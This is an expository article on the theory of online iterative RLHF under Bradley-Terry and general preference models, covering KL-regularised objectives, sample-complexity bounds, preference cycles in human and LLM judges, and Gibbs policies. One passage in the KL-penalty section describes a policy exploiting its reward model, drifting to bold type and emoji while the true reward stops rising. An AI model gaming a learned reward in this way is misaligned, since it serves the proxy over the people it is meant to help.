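# The theory of online iterative RLHF under Bradley-Terry and general preference models

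## How preference-based fine-tuning works and what a guarantee says

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements about which of two answers is better. It suits goals that are hard to state as rules, such as helpfulness or tone, because a person who cannot define a good answer can usually pick the better of two. Online iterative RLHF runs in rounds. In each round, the model answers a batch of prompts, a judge compares pairs of answers, and an optimiser adjusts the model, which then writes the answers for the next round.

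Researchers study how many comparisons this loop needs to reach a model close to the best one available. The number depends on what they assume about the judge. Most work uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which every answer has a hidden numerical reward and the answer with the higher reward is more likely to win when the gap is larger. Other work uses the general preference model, which assumes no rewards, only that for each pair of answers there is some probability that the first one wins. Both lines of work start from the same training pipeline and measure success in much the same way.

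### The pipeline

The standard method comes from InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, built it in three steps. First, they hired 40 contractors to write example answers and fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. Second, the contractors ranked several model outputs for the same prompt, and the team used rankings on 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts which output a labeller would prefer. Third, the team trained the language model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples answers from the model, scores them with the reward model and makes high-scoring answers more likely. This step used 31,000 prompts and no new human labels. Labellers preferred the outputs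 of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

Ouyang and colleagues noted that the second and third steps can be repeated indefinitely, with new comparisons collected on the current best model, although most of their own comparisons came from the supervised model. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports that the teams behind Anthropic's Claude and Meta's LLaMA 2 typically gave crowdworkers a new model each week and used their choices for the next update. The LLaMA 2 team started with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and collected about 1.4 million more over these iterations.

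Preference fine-tuning is now one of three stages of training after pretraining. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), still under revision in November 2026, lists the others as instruction fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which covers domains where answers can be checked for correctness. Preference fine-tuning deals mostly with style and other qualities that are hard to quantify.

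The second step has variants. A developer can replace the reward model, which scores one answer at a time, with a preference model, which reads the prompt and two answers and outputs the probability that the first is preferred. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward or preference model.

### One prompt, one action, one bit

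Reinforcement learning studies how to choose actions when the only information comes from the results of earlier choices. Its simplest setting is the bandit problem, named after the one-armed bandit, or slot machine. A gambler faces several machines, pulls one lever at a time and learns only about the lever just pulled. In a contextual bandit, the gambler also sees some information before each pull, and the best lever depends on that information.

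Xiong and colleagues cast RLHF in this form. The context is the prompt, x, drawn from a distribution d0. The action is the whole response, a. The policy, π, is the language model, which assigns a probability π(a|x) to every possible response to a prompt. Each interaction consists of a prompt, two responses a¹ and a², and one bit of feedback, y, which is 1 if the judge prefers a¹ and 0 if the judge prefers a². The probability that y is 1 is given by the preference function, P*(x, a¹, a²), which satisfies P*(x, a¹, a²) + P*(x, a², a¹) = 1.

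Each preference label carries little information. If P* is 0.7 for some pair, the label favours the first response with probability 0.7 and the second otherwise. It does not show whether the choice was close or how either response would have fared against a third.

Multi-step reinforcement learning problems use a Markov decision process, in which each action changes the state and so affects later choices. A single-turn answer doesn't need one, because the response ends the interaction, the next prompt does not depend on it, and the judge looks only at the finished text. One could treat every token as a separate action, but the state would just be the text so far, fully determined by the previous state and the chosen token. Treating the whole response as one action therefore loses nothing that matters to the verdict. However, the number of possible responses grows exponentially with length,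 so no procedure can try them all, and every guarantee depends on some way of generalising from the responses the judge has seen.

The simplification doesn't hold for conversations with several turns, because the user's reply depends on what the model wrote. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) analyses both the single-step and multi-step settings, and its bound for the multi-step setting has an extra factor equal to the square of the number of steps.

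### How the comparisons arrive

In offline learning, the learner has n comparisons collected in advance and cannot ask the judge for more. The result then depends on coverage, meaning how well the recorded responses represent those that determine the final policy's performance.

Batched online learning runs for T rounds. In each round, the training procedure updates two policies using all the data so far, draws m prompts, samples one response from each policy for every prompt, and collects a preference label for each pair. Xiong and colleagues call the setting hybrid if training starts with an existing set of comparisons, as it did for LLaMA 2.

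Fully sequential learning is the case m = 1, with a new policy after every comparison. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, call this infeasible for language models because each update takes a lot of computation. A run on a million comparisons would involve a million policies, each fitted to all the earlier data. Much of the sharpest theory still assumes this protocol, including *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) and the newest of these analyses, *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026). Comparing results requires care because T counts batches in papers on batched learning and single comparisons in papers on fully sequential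 learning.

The source of the labels matters as much as their timing. Xiong and colleagues classify PPO with a fixed reward model as offline, even though it generates new responses throughout training. This is the right classification for the theory, because the scores on those responses are pseudo-labels from a reward model trained on old comparisons, and they contain no new information about the judge. If the reward model is wrong about some kind of response, generating more such responses only repeats the error. Fresh labels from the true judge can correct it.

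Pseudo-labels can still help in practice. Xiong and colleagues note that DPO works better on responses sampled to suit the learned reward than on the original dataset alone, and they hypothesise that a reward model generalises better than a policy trained on the same number of samples. But a theorem about online learning is stated in terms of queries to the true judge, so it does not apply to a loop that never queries one. The distinction is less clear in experiments, because researchers often use a large model in place of the human. That model's labels are fresh if it also defines success in the final evaluation, but they are pseudo-labels if people define success.

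### Estimating the judge

The analysed algorithms mostly estimate the judge by maximum likelihood: among a set of candidates, choose the one that makes the observed labels most probable. For a candidate preference function P, the quantity to maximise is the log-likelihood

ℓ(P) = Σ [ y log P(x, a¹, a²) + (1 − y) log P(x, a², a¹) ],

where the sum runs over all comparisons so far and log is the natural logarithm. Suppose the judge has compared the same two responses ten times and the first won seven. A candidate that puts the probability of winning at 0.5 scores −6.93, one that puts it at 0.7 scores −6.11, and one that puts it at 0.9 scores −7.65. The middle candidate wins. Under the Bradley-Terry model each candidate is a reward function, and the difference between two rewards fixes P. When the feedback is a rating and not a comparison, as in the 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues, least squares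 takes the place of maximum likelihood.

The set of candidates is the function class. Most of the papers assume it is finite, with N members, and their bounds then depend on N only through its logarithm. This is because the chance that a given wrong candidate fits the data well by luck shrinks exponentially as data accumulate. Keeping that chance below δ/N for each candidate keeps the chance that any wrong candidate fits well by luck below δ, and this takes a number of comparisons proportional to log(N/δ). Log N is about 14 for a million candidates and about 28 for a trillion. For infinite classes, the covering number replaces N. It is the smallest number of functions such that every member of the class lies within a chosen distance of one of them. Xiong and colleagues use an infinite class of rewards that are linear in d known features of the prompt and response.

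Realizability is the assumption that the candidate class contains P*, or the true reward. Nobody can check this directly because P* and the true reward are unknown. The assumption is plausible for a large neural network and much less plausible for a small linear model. If it fails, more data lead only to the best wrong candidate, and the guarantees no longer hold as stated.

The theorems of Xiong and colleagues and Ye and colleagues also assume an oracle, a black box that returns the exact best policy for any estimated reward or preference function. They count comparisons, which take human time, rather than computation. They don't address how to train a real network to reach that best policy.

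### The penalty for leaving the starting model

Maximising the estimated reward alone works badly because human comparisons cover only a tiny fraction of possible interactions, as Zhao, Ye and colleagues point out in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (2024). A policy trained this way drifts towards responses on which the reward model has no data. For example, it may fill its answers with bold type and emoji. Xiong and colleagues describe what typically happens when a policy is trained against a reward model fitted to the starting model's responses. The learned and true rewards rise together at first, but as the policy moves away from the responses in the training set, the learned reward keeps rising and the true reward stops rising with it.

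The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, π0, which is the model as it stood before preference training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures the distance:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(a|x) log [ π(a|x) / π0(a|x) ],

with the sum over all responses a to the prompt x. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. Take a prompt with only two possible responses, A and B, to which π0 gives probability 0.5 each. If π gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.8 × log 1.6 + 0.2 × log 0.4, or about 0.19. Had π0 given A a probability of only 0.001, the same π would lie at a divergence of about 5.0. Raising the probability of something the reference model almost never writes is expensive. The order of the arguments matters as well: in the first example KL(π0‖π) is 0.22, not 0.19.

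For a policy with reward function r*, the penalised objective is

J(π) = E[ r*(x, a) ] − β E[ KL(π‖π0) ],

with averages over prompts and the policy's own responses. The KL weight β sets the strength of the penalty. If A earns a reward of 1, B earns 0, and π0 is even between them, three policies compare as follows.

| Probability of A | KL divergence | J at β = 0.1 | J at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
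| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.19 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.31 |

Always answering A is the best of the three under the weak penalty but worse than not training at all under the strong one. Real divergences are much larger than these because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. Xiong and colleagues cite values above 25 between a PPO-trained model and its starting point. Ye and colleagues measured an average of 456 between two models in Google's Gemma family, with 7 billion and 2 billion parameters.

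J subtracts the penalty from the true reward, so even a developer with a perfect estimate of the judge would aim for a policy near π0. The usual argument for the penalty, that the learned judge has errors, therefore explains why engineers need it during training but not why it belongs in the definition of the best policy. Ye and colleagues give two reasons for including it there. First, the labellers may be unrepresentative, or careless for lack of time, so even the "true" judge deserves only limited trust. Second, the penalty keeps the best policy random, as a language model should be, whereas a policy that maximised reward alone would give a single answer to each prompt. In practice developers choose β by trial, while the theory treats it as given.

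Notation for the weight varies between papers, so from here on it is always β. Xiong and colleagues write it as η. The papers led by Ye, Wu, Lee and Wang, and both papers led by Zhao, use 1/η, so a large η in their theorems means a weak penalty. A factor of η in their bounds becomes 1/β, and exp(η) becomes exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Several of the papers use β for other quantities, such as a factor that scales the width of a confidence region in Xiong's and the curvature of the penalty in Lee's. The reference policy also appears as π_ref.

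### Reading a guarantee

Under realizability, a typical guarantee is that some number of comparisons suffices to find an ε-optimal policy with probability at least 1 − δ. In the Bradley-Terry case, ε-optimal means J(π*) − J(π) ≤ ε, where π* is the policy that maximises J. Rewards usually lie between 0 and 1, so ε = 0.01 allows a gap in penalised reward of one hundredth of the reward range. Under general preferences there is no reward to compare, so the gap is how far the policy's penalised win rate against its worst-case opponent falls below the equilibrium value. The probability 1 − δ is over the randomness in the training data, which comes from the prompts, the policies' responses and the judge's choices, so it doesn't measure how likely a given user is to like a given answer.

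The main online theorem of Ye and colleagues gives all the constants. With T rounds, where T depends on the complexity of the function class, each round needs m = 18 T log(2TN/δ)/ε² comparisons. For an easy problem with T = 10, N = 1 million candidates, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the total is about 3.6 million comparisons. Cutting δ by a factor of a hundred raises it to 4.4 million, squaring the number of candidates raises it to 6.1 million, and halving ε raises it to 14.3 million. Higher confidence or a larger class therefore adds relatively few comparisons, provided T stays the same, while greater accuracy adds many. These figures are worst-case upper bounds, which are useful for seeing how the total scales but are poor forecasts of what a project will need. The theorem also guarantees only that at least one of the T policies is good, and finding it takes a validation set, which the total excludes.

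The sequential papers report regret instead. Regret is the sum of the gaps of all the policies used:

Regret(T) = Σ [ J(π*) − J(πt) ], for t = 1 to T.

Regret counts poor policies during learning as well as at the end. A regret bound also gives the number of comparisons needed to reach a target gap, because a policy picked at random from the T policies has an expected gap of exactly Regret(T)/T. The 2025 paper by Zhao and colleagues uses this online-to-batch conversion to compare its regret bound with earlier results on sample counts, and Lee and colleagues note that the conversion also works for general preferences.

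Regret that grows like √T gives an average gap of 1/√T, which falls to ε when T reaches 1/ε². Regret that grows like log T gives an average gap of (log T)/T, which falls to ε when T is about 1/ε, up to a logarithmic factor. With all constants set to 1, the number of comparisons needed is:

| Target gap ε | √T regret | log T regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 36 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | about 650 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | about 9,100 |

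The left-hand column gives the classical rate. Wu and colleagues recall that ordinary reinforcement learning, with no KL penalty, has matching lower bounds showing that no algorithm can do better than √T regret or 1/ε² samples in the worst case. The first analyses of RLHF with the penalty, by Xiong and colleagues and Ye and colleagues, also obtained 1/ε². The later papers obtain the rates in the right-hand column.

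Constants decide how much the faster rate is worth, and the most important constant is β. In their 2024 paper Zhao and colleagues proved that, when the feedback is a numerical reward, any algorithm needs on the order of

min( log N/(βε), log N/ε² )

rounds on some problem, where N is now the covering number, for gaps below 1/256 and KL weights below 1/4. The first term is the smaller one exactly when ε is below β. A weaker penalty therefore postpones the 1/ε rate to finer levels of accuracy, and as β goes to zero the classical 1/ε² is all that remains.

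## Bradley-Terry and general preference models

For a fixed prompt x, P(A≻B) is shorthand for P*(x, A, B). The general preference model requires only that P(A≻B) + P(B≻A) = 1 for every pair, which implies P(A≻A) = 1/2. It does not relate different pairs to each other, so P(A≻B) and P(B≻C) place no restriction on P(A≻C).

The Bradley-Terry model connects all the pairs. It assumes that each response a to a prompt x has a reward r*(x, a), and that

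P*(x, a, b) = σ( r*(x, a) − r*(x, b) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns a difference in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no response can win more than about 73% of the time, so representing a judge with stronger preferences requires a wider range. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt does not change the probabilities, so comparisons can determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt.

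### What Bradley-Terry adds

Bradley-Terry's most visible addition to the general model is the reward, a single number that summarises how a response fares against every rival. With n responses, this reduces the number of free parameters from n(n−1)/2, one probability for each pair, to n−1 (see the review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model*, 2026). For 100 responses, the reduction is from 4,950 to 99.

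Rewards also put the responses in order, so Bradley-Terry preferences are transitive. They satisfy both weak and strong stochastic transitivity. Weak stochastic transitivity means that if A beats B at least half the time, and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity means that, under the same conditions, A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C.

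Bradley-Terry's most demanding requirement is that odds multiply along a chain of comparisons. The odds of A over B are P(A≻B) divided by P(B≻A), and their logarithm equals the difference in reward. The odds multiply because reward differences add. If A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C equally often, the odds are 4 to 1 in each case, so the odds of A over C have to be 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94. The table holds the first two probabilities fixed and varies the third.

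| P(A≻C) | Weak transitivity | Strong transitivity | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | holds | holds | holds |
| 0.85 | holds | holds | fails |
| 0.70 | holds | fails | fails |
| 0.20 | fails | fails | fails |

The general preference model allows all four rows. The last row is a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.8.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that Bradley-Terry fits if and only if each response has a positive number h, the exponential of its reward, such that the odds of a over b equal h(a)/h(b). The odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must then multiply to 1, because the h's cancel. In the cycle they multiply to 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, so Bradley-Terry does not fit.

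*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long et al., 2025) requires only that the response preferred more than half the time have the higher reward, whatever the exact probabilities. It proves that, if there are no exact ties, such a reward exists if and only if the preferences contain no cycle. One therefore exists for each of the first three rows of the table, but not for the cycle.

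### Fitting a reward to a cycle

Suppose a developer fits a Bradley-Terry model to preferences that follow the 0.8 cycle, with each pair compared equally often. No response does better than the others overall, so the maximum-likelihood fit gives all three the same reward and predicts 0.5 for every pair, even though the judge prefers one response in each pair 80% of the time. The model's log loss, the average negative log of the probability it gave to each observed label, is 0.693. A model that knew the true probabilities would have a log loss of 0.500.

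Suppose the data contain only A–B and B–C comparisons. Bradley-Terry fits these perfectly, with a log loss of 0.500, but predicts that A beats C 94% of the time, when the true rate is 20%. A held-out test set containing only the same two kinds of comparison would not reveal the mistake. On A–C comparisons, the log loss would be 2.28, more than three times the loss from always predicting 50%.

Pukdee and colleagues prove the general rule behind both results. Apart from a constant, the Bradley-Terry training loss is proportional to the average KL divergence between the judge's true probability and the fitted one, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. If Bradley-Terry is true, the weights don't affect the fitted probabilities on the pairs the data cover, because the fit can bring every divergence to zero at once. Otherwise, the fit has to accept larger errors on some pairs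 to reduce errors on others, and the weights determine which pairs it fits more closely.

In online training the policy sets the weights, because it generates the responses that the judge compares. Suppose the policy gives B with probability 0.8 and A and C with probability 0.1 each, and the training procedure draws both responses from it. Among pairs of different responses, only one in 17 consists of A and C, so the fit is close to the one with no A–C data.

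| Comparisons in the data | Fitted P(A≻B) | Fitted P(A≻C) | Log loss on those comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs equally often | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Two samples from the policy that favours B | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Only A–B and B–C | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Truth | 0.80 | 0.20 | |

An optimiser that follows this reward will make A the most common response. If A then has probability 0.8 and the developer fits a new reward to the new comparisons alone, B–C is the rare pair and the same arithmetic gives C the highest reward. The next round favours B, as at the start, because each round promotes the response that beats the current favourite. Pooling the data from all rounds, as the analysed algorithms do, reduces these swings. But as the pairs become equally common in the data, the pooled fit approaches equal rewards, which provide no signal for optimisation.

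### How consistent people produce a cycle

Pooled preferences can form a cycle even when every labeller is rational. Liu and colleagues give the standard example, which goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. One third of the labellers rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two of the three groups therefore prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A reward function can represent each group's ranking, but the algorithm receives only the pooled labels. If each comparison goes to a random labeller, every preference in the cycle has probability 2/3.

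Disagreement between people with consistent rankings can only produce a cycle of limited strength. A consistent ranking can agree with at most two of the three statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A", so the three probabilities sum to at most 2 for any mix of such rankings. The three equal groups reach that limit. The 0.8 cycle sums to 2.4, so at least some of the individual judgements must be inconsistent.

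How likely is a cycle? Liu and colleagues study m labellers who each rank n responses strictly. For n = 3 there are six possible rankings, and in a simulation about 6% of the ways of dividing labellers among them produced a majority cycle. With more responses a cycle becomes almost certain. If there are at least three labellers, and each independently picks one of the possible rankings uniformly at random, then

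probability of at least one cycle ≥ 1 − c₁ exp(−c₂ n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. They prove a bound of the same form for the Luce model, in which a labeller builds a ranking from the top down and picks each next response with a probability proportional to its weight. In that version all the weights must stay between two fixed positive limits however many responses there are, and the constants depend on those limits and on m.

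The theorem supports a narrower claim than Liu and colleagues' conclusion that reward models will, with high probability, fail to capture human preferences. It counts a single cyclic triple among the n responses as a failure, even if the majorities are slim and all three responses are poor. The uniform version assumes that labellers have no tastes in common. The Luce version allows common tastes, but under it a labeller places response i above response j with probability λi/(λi + λj), where the λ's are the weights, which is exactly Bradley-Terry with reward log λ. If a different labeller judges each comparison, the labels contain no systematic cycle. The cycles in the theorem come from the majority votes of a fixed panel of m people, and a project that hires many labellers and gives each comparison to one of them is closer to the different-labeller case. The three-group example is harder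 to dismiss, because there the population itself has cyclic preferences and hiring more people does not remove them.

### Evidence from people

Economists faced the same question about utility, their counterpart to reward. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued from experiments and theory that in many economic situations no utility function can even approximately reflect people's preferences. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, noted that earlier experiments, including May's, had found no significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity, and set out to produce one.

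Tversky used five gambles. The first offered a 7-in-24 chance of $5.00 and the last an 11-in-24 chance of $4.00, with the others evenly spaced between them. A spinner showed the chances without numbers, so neighbouring gambles looked about equally likely to pay. Tversky expected some people to choose the larger prize when the chances looked similar and the better chance when they clearly differed. After a preliminary session with 18 Harvard students, he selected eight who seemed to choose this way and had them judge every pair 20 times over five weeks. Six violated weak transitivity, five of them significantly. One student preferred each gamble to the next in 75% to 85% of trials but preferred the first to the last in only 15%. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds multiply along that chain, so the model would predict more than 99% for the first over the last.

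A labeller could reasonably judge written answers by the same rule, choosing the better-written answer when two seem about equally accurate and the more accurate one when one is clearly more accurate. If each answer in a series is slightly better written and slightly less accurate than the one before, the labeller's preferences could then form a cycle.

It is less clear how often people choose like this. Tversky selected participants and designed gambles to elicit cycles, and wrote that the experiments did not address whether human preferences are transitive in general. Birnbaum (2010) tested rules of this family on choices between gambles and found that few people followed any of them. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, reanalysed Tversky's data and data from more than 20 other studies. They assumed that a person's ranking could change over time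 but was always consistent, and tested whether the choice probabilities stayed within the limits this implies. Violations of those limits were no more common than the roughly 5% expected by chance.

That result supports the view that people choose rationally, but Bradley-Terry can still fail to model their choices. Regenwetter and colleagues describe an adviser who teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearest of three meeting places, A, B and C. The adviser follows one consistent rule, yet over the three days prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each two thirds of the time. A reward model that isn't told which building the adviser is in can't represent these preferences, just as it can't represent those of the three groups.

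### Evidence from language-model judges

Consistency matters just as much when the judge is a language model. Researchers usually measure it by counting cyclic triples, and these counts should be compared with a baseline. If three responses are equally good and the judge picks at random, a quarter of triples are cyclic. A judge that follows Bradley-Terry exactly, with the probabilities 0.8, 0.8 and 0.94 from the first row of the table above, still produces a cycle in 7.5% of triples if it samples one verdict per pair.

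Most of the measured rates are no higher than this. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two OpenAI models compare answers to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a benchmark for chatbots. For any given trio of chatbots, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were cyclic on 4% to 8% of instructions, and those of the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo on 21% to 23%. With GPT-4-Turbo, cycles were most common when the three chatbots were about equally good. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which covers long answers to questions, reports violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judges compare summaries and found average rates of 0.8% to 4.1%. They also found at least one cycle in 33% to 67% of documents, depending on the judge and the criterion. These shares are much higher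 than the average rates because each document has eight summaries, which make 56 triples, so even a rate of 0.8% gives nearly one cycle for every two documents.

Part of the inconsistency comes from the order in which the judge reads the two answers. When GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge, over 96% of instructions showed this position bias in at least one comparison, and Xu and colleagues found more cycles where the bias was stronger. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) keeps only verdicts that stay the same when the answers swap places. At most 1.7% of the remaining triples were cyclic, although some of the samples were small. Position bias doesn't explain every cycle, since Xu and colleagues still found some among GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts that didn't depend on the order. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced its position bias but increased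 the number of cycles. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also reports more intransitivity with step-by-step reasoning, even though accuracy improved.

A judge can have few preference cycles and still not fit the Bradley-Terry model, as the second and third rows of the earlier table show. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested a model called JEV on every pair among 80 responses. Weak transitivity held in 98% of the ordered triples tested, but strong transitivity held in only 80%. JEV's choices of the better response were consistent, but the strengths of its preferences were much less so.

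Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether noise could account for such failures in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They asked seven open-weight models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes, repeating every pair in both orders and under four wordings. Violations of strong transitivity were larger than random noise around any single ranking would produce, even with the wording and order held fixed. A mixture of several Bradley-Terry models often predicted held-out choices better than a single one did, as if one judge held several rankings, like those of the groups in the three-group example, and answered sometimes from one and sometimes from another. For Gemma 3 12B, however, a single ranking sufficed on three of the four tasks. The items were short and simple, unlike the long answers that a judge compares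 in preference training.

### The case for Bradley-Terry

The assumption that odds multiply along a chain causes problems, but it also makes Bradley-Terry efficient. Comparisons of A with B and of B with C provide information about A and C, even if no one compares those two directly. If the assumption is nearly right, a developer can rank many responses from a small share of the possible pairs. Choosing the best of 64 responses also takes only 64 reward model evaluations, whereas comparing every pair takes 2,016.

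Real cycles may also be too weak to matter much. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) used data on elections, games and jokes to fit models that allow cycles. In the most cyclic triple it reports from a fitted model, the weakest of the three preferences had a probability of 0.59. If all three preferences in a cycle have probability 0.59, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to all pairs equally has a log loss 0.016 higher than the true probabilities do, compared with 0.193 higher for the 0.8 cycle. Missing pairs are still a danger, because without A–C comparisons the fitted model would give A a 67% chance of being preferred to C, when the true chance is 41%.

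The largest test on human votes mostly favours Bradley-Terry. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose et al., 2026) analysed 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers from two chatbots. It found that odds do not multiply as Bradley-Terry predicts when the chatbots are closely related. Votes between versions of the same model were more one-sided than predicted, as if the score gap were 37% larger. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3%. But correcting for this barely changed the leaderboard, and preference models that allow cycles predicted new votes barely better than Bradley-Terry.

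Arena scores average over prompts, which can hide cycles on individual prompts. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were cyclic on some instructions but produced no cycle among 20 chatbots overall. Preference training uses comparisons on single prompts, where the case for Bradley-Terry is weaker. Bakshi and colleagues also hypothesize that their finding applies to reward models, because two samples from the same policy are as closely related as possible.

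Ye and colleagues argue against Bradley-Terry partly because trained reward models predict human choices only about 70% of the time. This is weak evidence, since even a perfect Bradley-Terry model would be right only 70% of the time if the judge preferred the better response in each pair with probability 0.7.

Some developers treat preference cycles as errors to remove. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) uses them to identify unreliable verdicts from an AI judge before training. Its guarantees assume that a true ranking exists and that cycles come mostly from random error. The paper acknowledges, however, that real cycles can arise when answers have several merits, such as accuracy and creativity. If real cycles are common, the filter removes information that a general preference model is meant to capture.

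A developer can also make Bradley-Terry true by construction. Pukdee and colleagues show that it holds whenever the winning and losing responses come from two independent sources, such as a strong model writing all the winners and a weak one writing all the losers. The fitted reward is then the log of the ratio of the response's probabilities under the two sources. It measures how the sources differ, which may not be what people care about.

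### A middle case: the bilinear model

A completely general preference function is hard to learn, since each pair could need its own data. Lee and colleagues study a compromise, the generalised bilinear preference model. Each response has a vector of d known features, φ(x, a), of length at most 1, and

P*(x, a, b) = μ( φ(x, a)ᵀ Θ φ(x, b) ).

Here Θ is an unknown d × d matrix and μ is a known increasing function with μ(z) + μ(−z) = 1, such as the sigmoid. The matrix is skew-symmetric (Θᵀ = −Θ), so swapping the two responses flips the sign of the score, and the two probabilities sum to one. Lee and colleagues also cap the size of Θ and limit its rank, the number of linearly independent columns, to 2r. The slope of μ must stay above some positive number over the possible scores, because otherwise different values of Θ could give almost identical labels.

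Two features are enough for the 0.8 cycle. Place the responses at equal angles around a circle:

φ(A) = (1, 0), φ(B) = (−1/2, √3/2), φ(C) = (−1/2, −√3/2),

and let Θ have rows (0, 1.60) and (−1.60, 0). The score of A against B is 1.60 × √3/2 = 1.386, which is log 4, and the sigmoid turns it into 0.8. B against C and C against A give the same score. Each response beats the one a third of a turn anticlockwise from it, and since a circle has no top, there is no best response.

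Bradley-Terry fits into the same form. If each response a has the features (r(a), 1) and Θ has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), the score of a against b is r(a) − r(b). The features can be scaled down if necessary to keep their length within 1, with Θ scaled up to match. This matrix also has rank 2, so the smallest bilinear model can represent either a full ranking or a cycle, depending on the features. With a separate feature for every response and no limit on rank or size, the model can represent any general preference function whose probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1.

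The number of unknowns depends on the features and the rank, not on how many responses exist. With 100 features, a linear Bradley-Terry reward has 100 unknown weights, a bilinear model of rank 2 has 197, and a bilinear model with no limit on rank has 4,950. Earlier theory on general preferences often assumed features of each pair of responses. Lee and colleagues need only features of single responses, which they consider closer to what is available in practice.

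The extra flexibility helps when the data contain real cycles. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) develops a related low-rank model and applies it to professional tennis and the video game StarCraft II. The model outperformed the alternatives on intransitive data and still performed well when the data were mostly transitive. Similar models gave almost no improvement on the Arena votes. The theory of Lee and colleagues assumes the features are known and learns only Θ. The cycle in the example above comes entirely from the features, and a feature map that placed A, B and C along a line through the origin would give each pair a score of zero for any Θ.

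## What the best policy is under each model

A preference model describes how the judge chooses, but the developer must still decide what the policy should achieve. Under Bradley-Terry, the usual aim is to maximize reward minus the KL penalty. Under a general preference model, which has no rewards, the aim is a policy that no opponent can beat when the penalty applies to both sides. Both aims lead to a policy that reweights π0 by an exponential factor, but the two policies generally differ, even when the judge follows Bradley-Terry exactly. A policy can choose its answers to each prompt separately, so the formulas below consider one prompt at a time and omit x.

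### The Gibbs policy

For a single prompt, the penalised objective is

J(π) = Σ π(a) r*(a) − β Σ π(a) log [ π(a) / π0(a) ].

Its solution is the Gibbs policy, named after a distribution from statistical physics:

πr(a) = π0(a) exp( r*(a)/β ) / Z, with Z = Σ π0(b) exp( r*(b)/β ).

The proof takes two lines. Taking logarithms of the definition gives r*(a) = β log [ πr(a)/π0(a) ] + β log Z. Substituting this for the reward in J gives

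J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖πr).

The first term does not depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals πr. The Gibbs policy πr is therefore the only optimum, and any other policy π has an objective value lower by exactly β KL(π‖πr).

In the earlier example, A had a reward of 1, B had a reward of 0, and π0 gave each a probability of 0.5. At β = 1, the Gibbs policy gives A a probability of 0.73 and scores 0.62, slightly better than the 0.61 for the policy that gave A a probability of 0.8. At β = 0.1, the Gibbs policy gives A a probability above 0.9999.

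The constant that comparisons leave undetermined doesn't matter here, because adding it to every reward multiplies Z and the numerator by the same factor. The Gibbs policy needs only reward differences, which under Bradley-Terry are the logarithms of the judge's odds:

πr(a)/πr(b) = [ π0(a)/π0(b) ] × [ P(a≻b)/P(b≻a) ]^(1/β).

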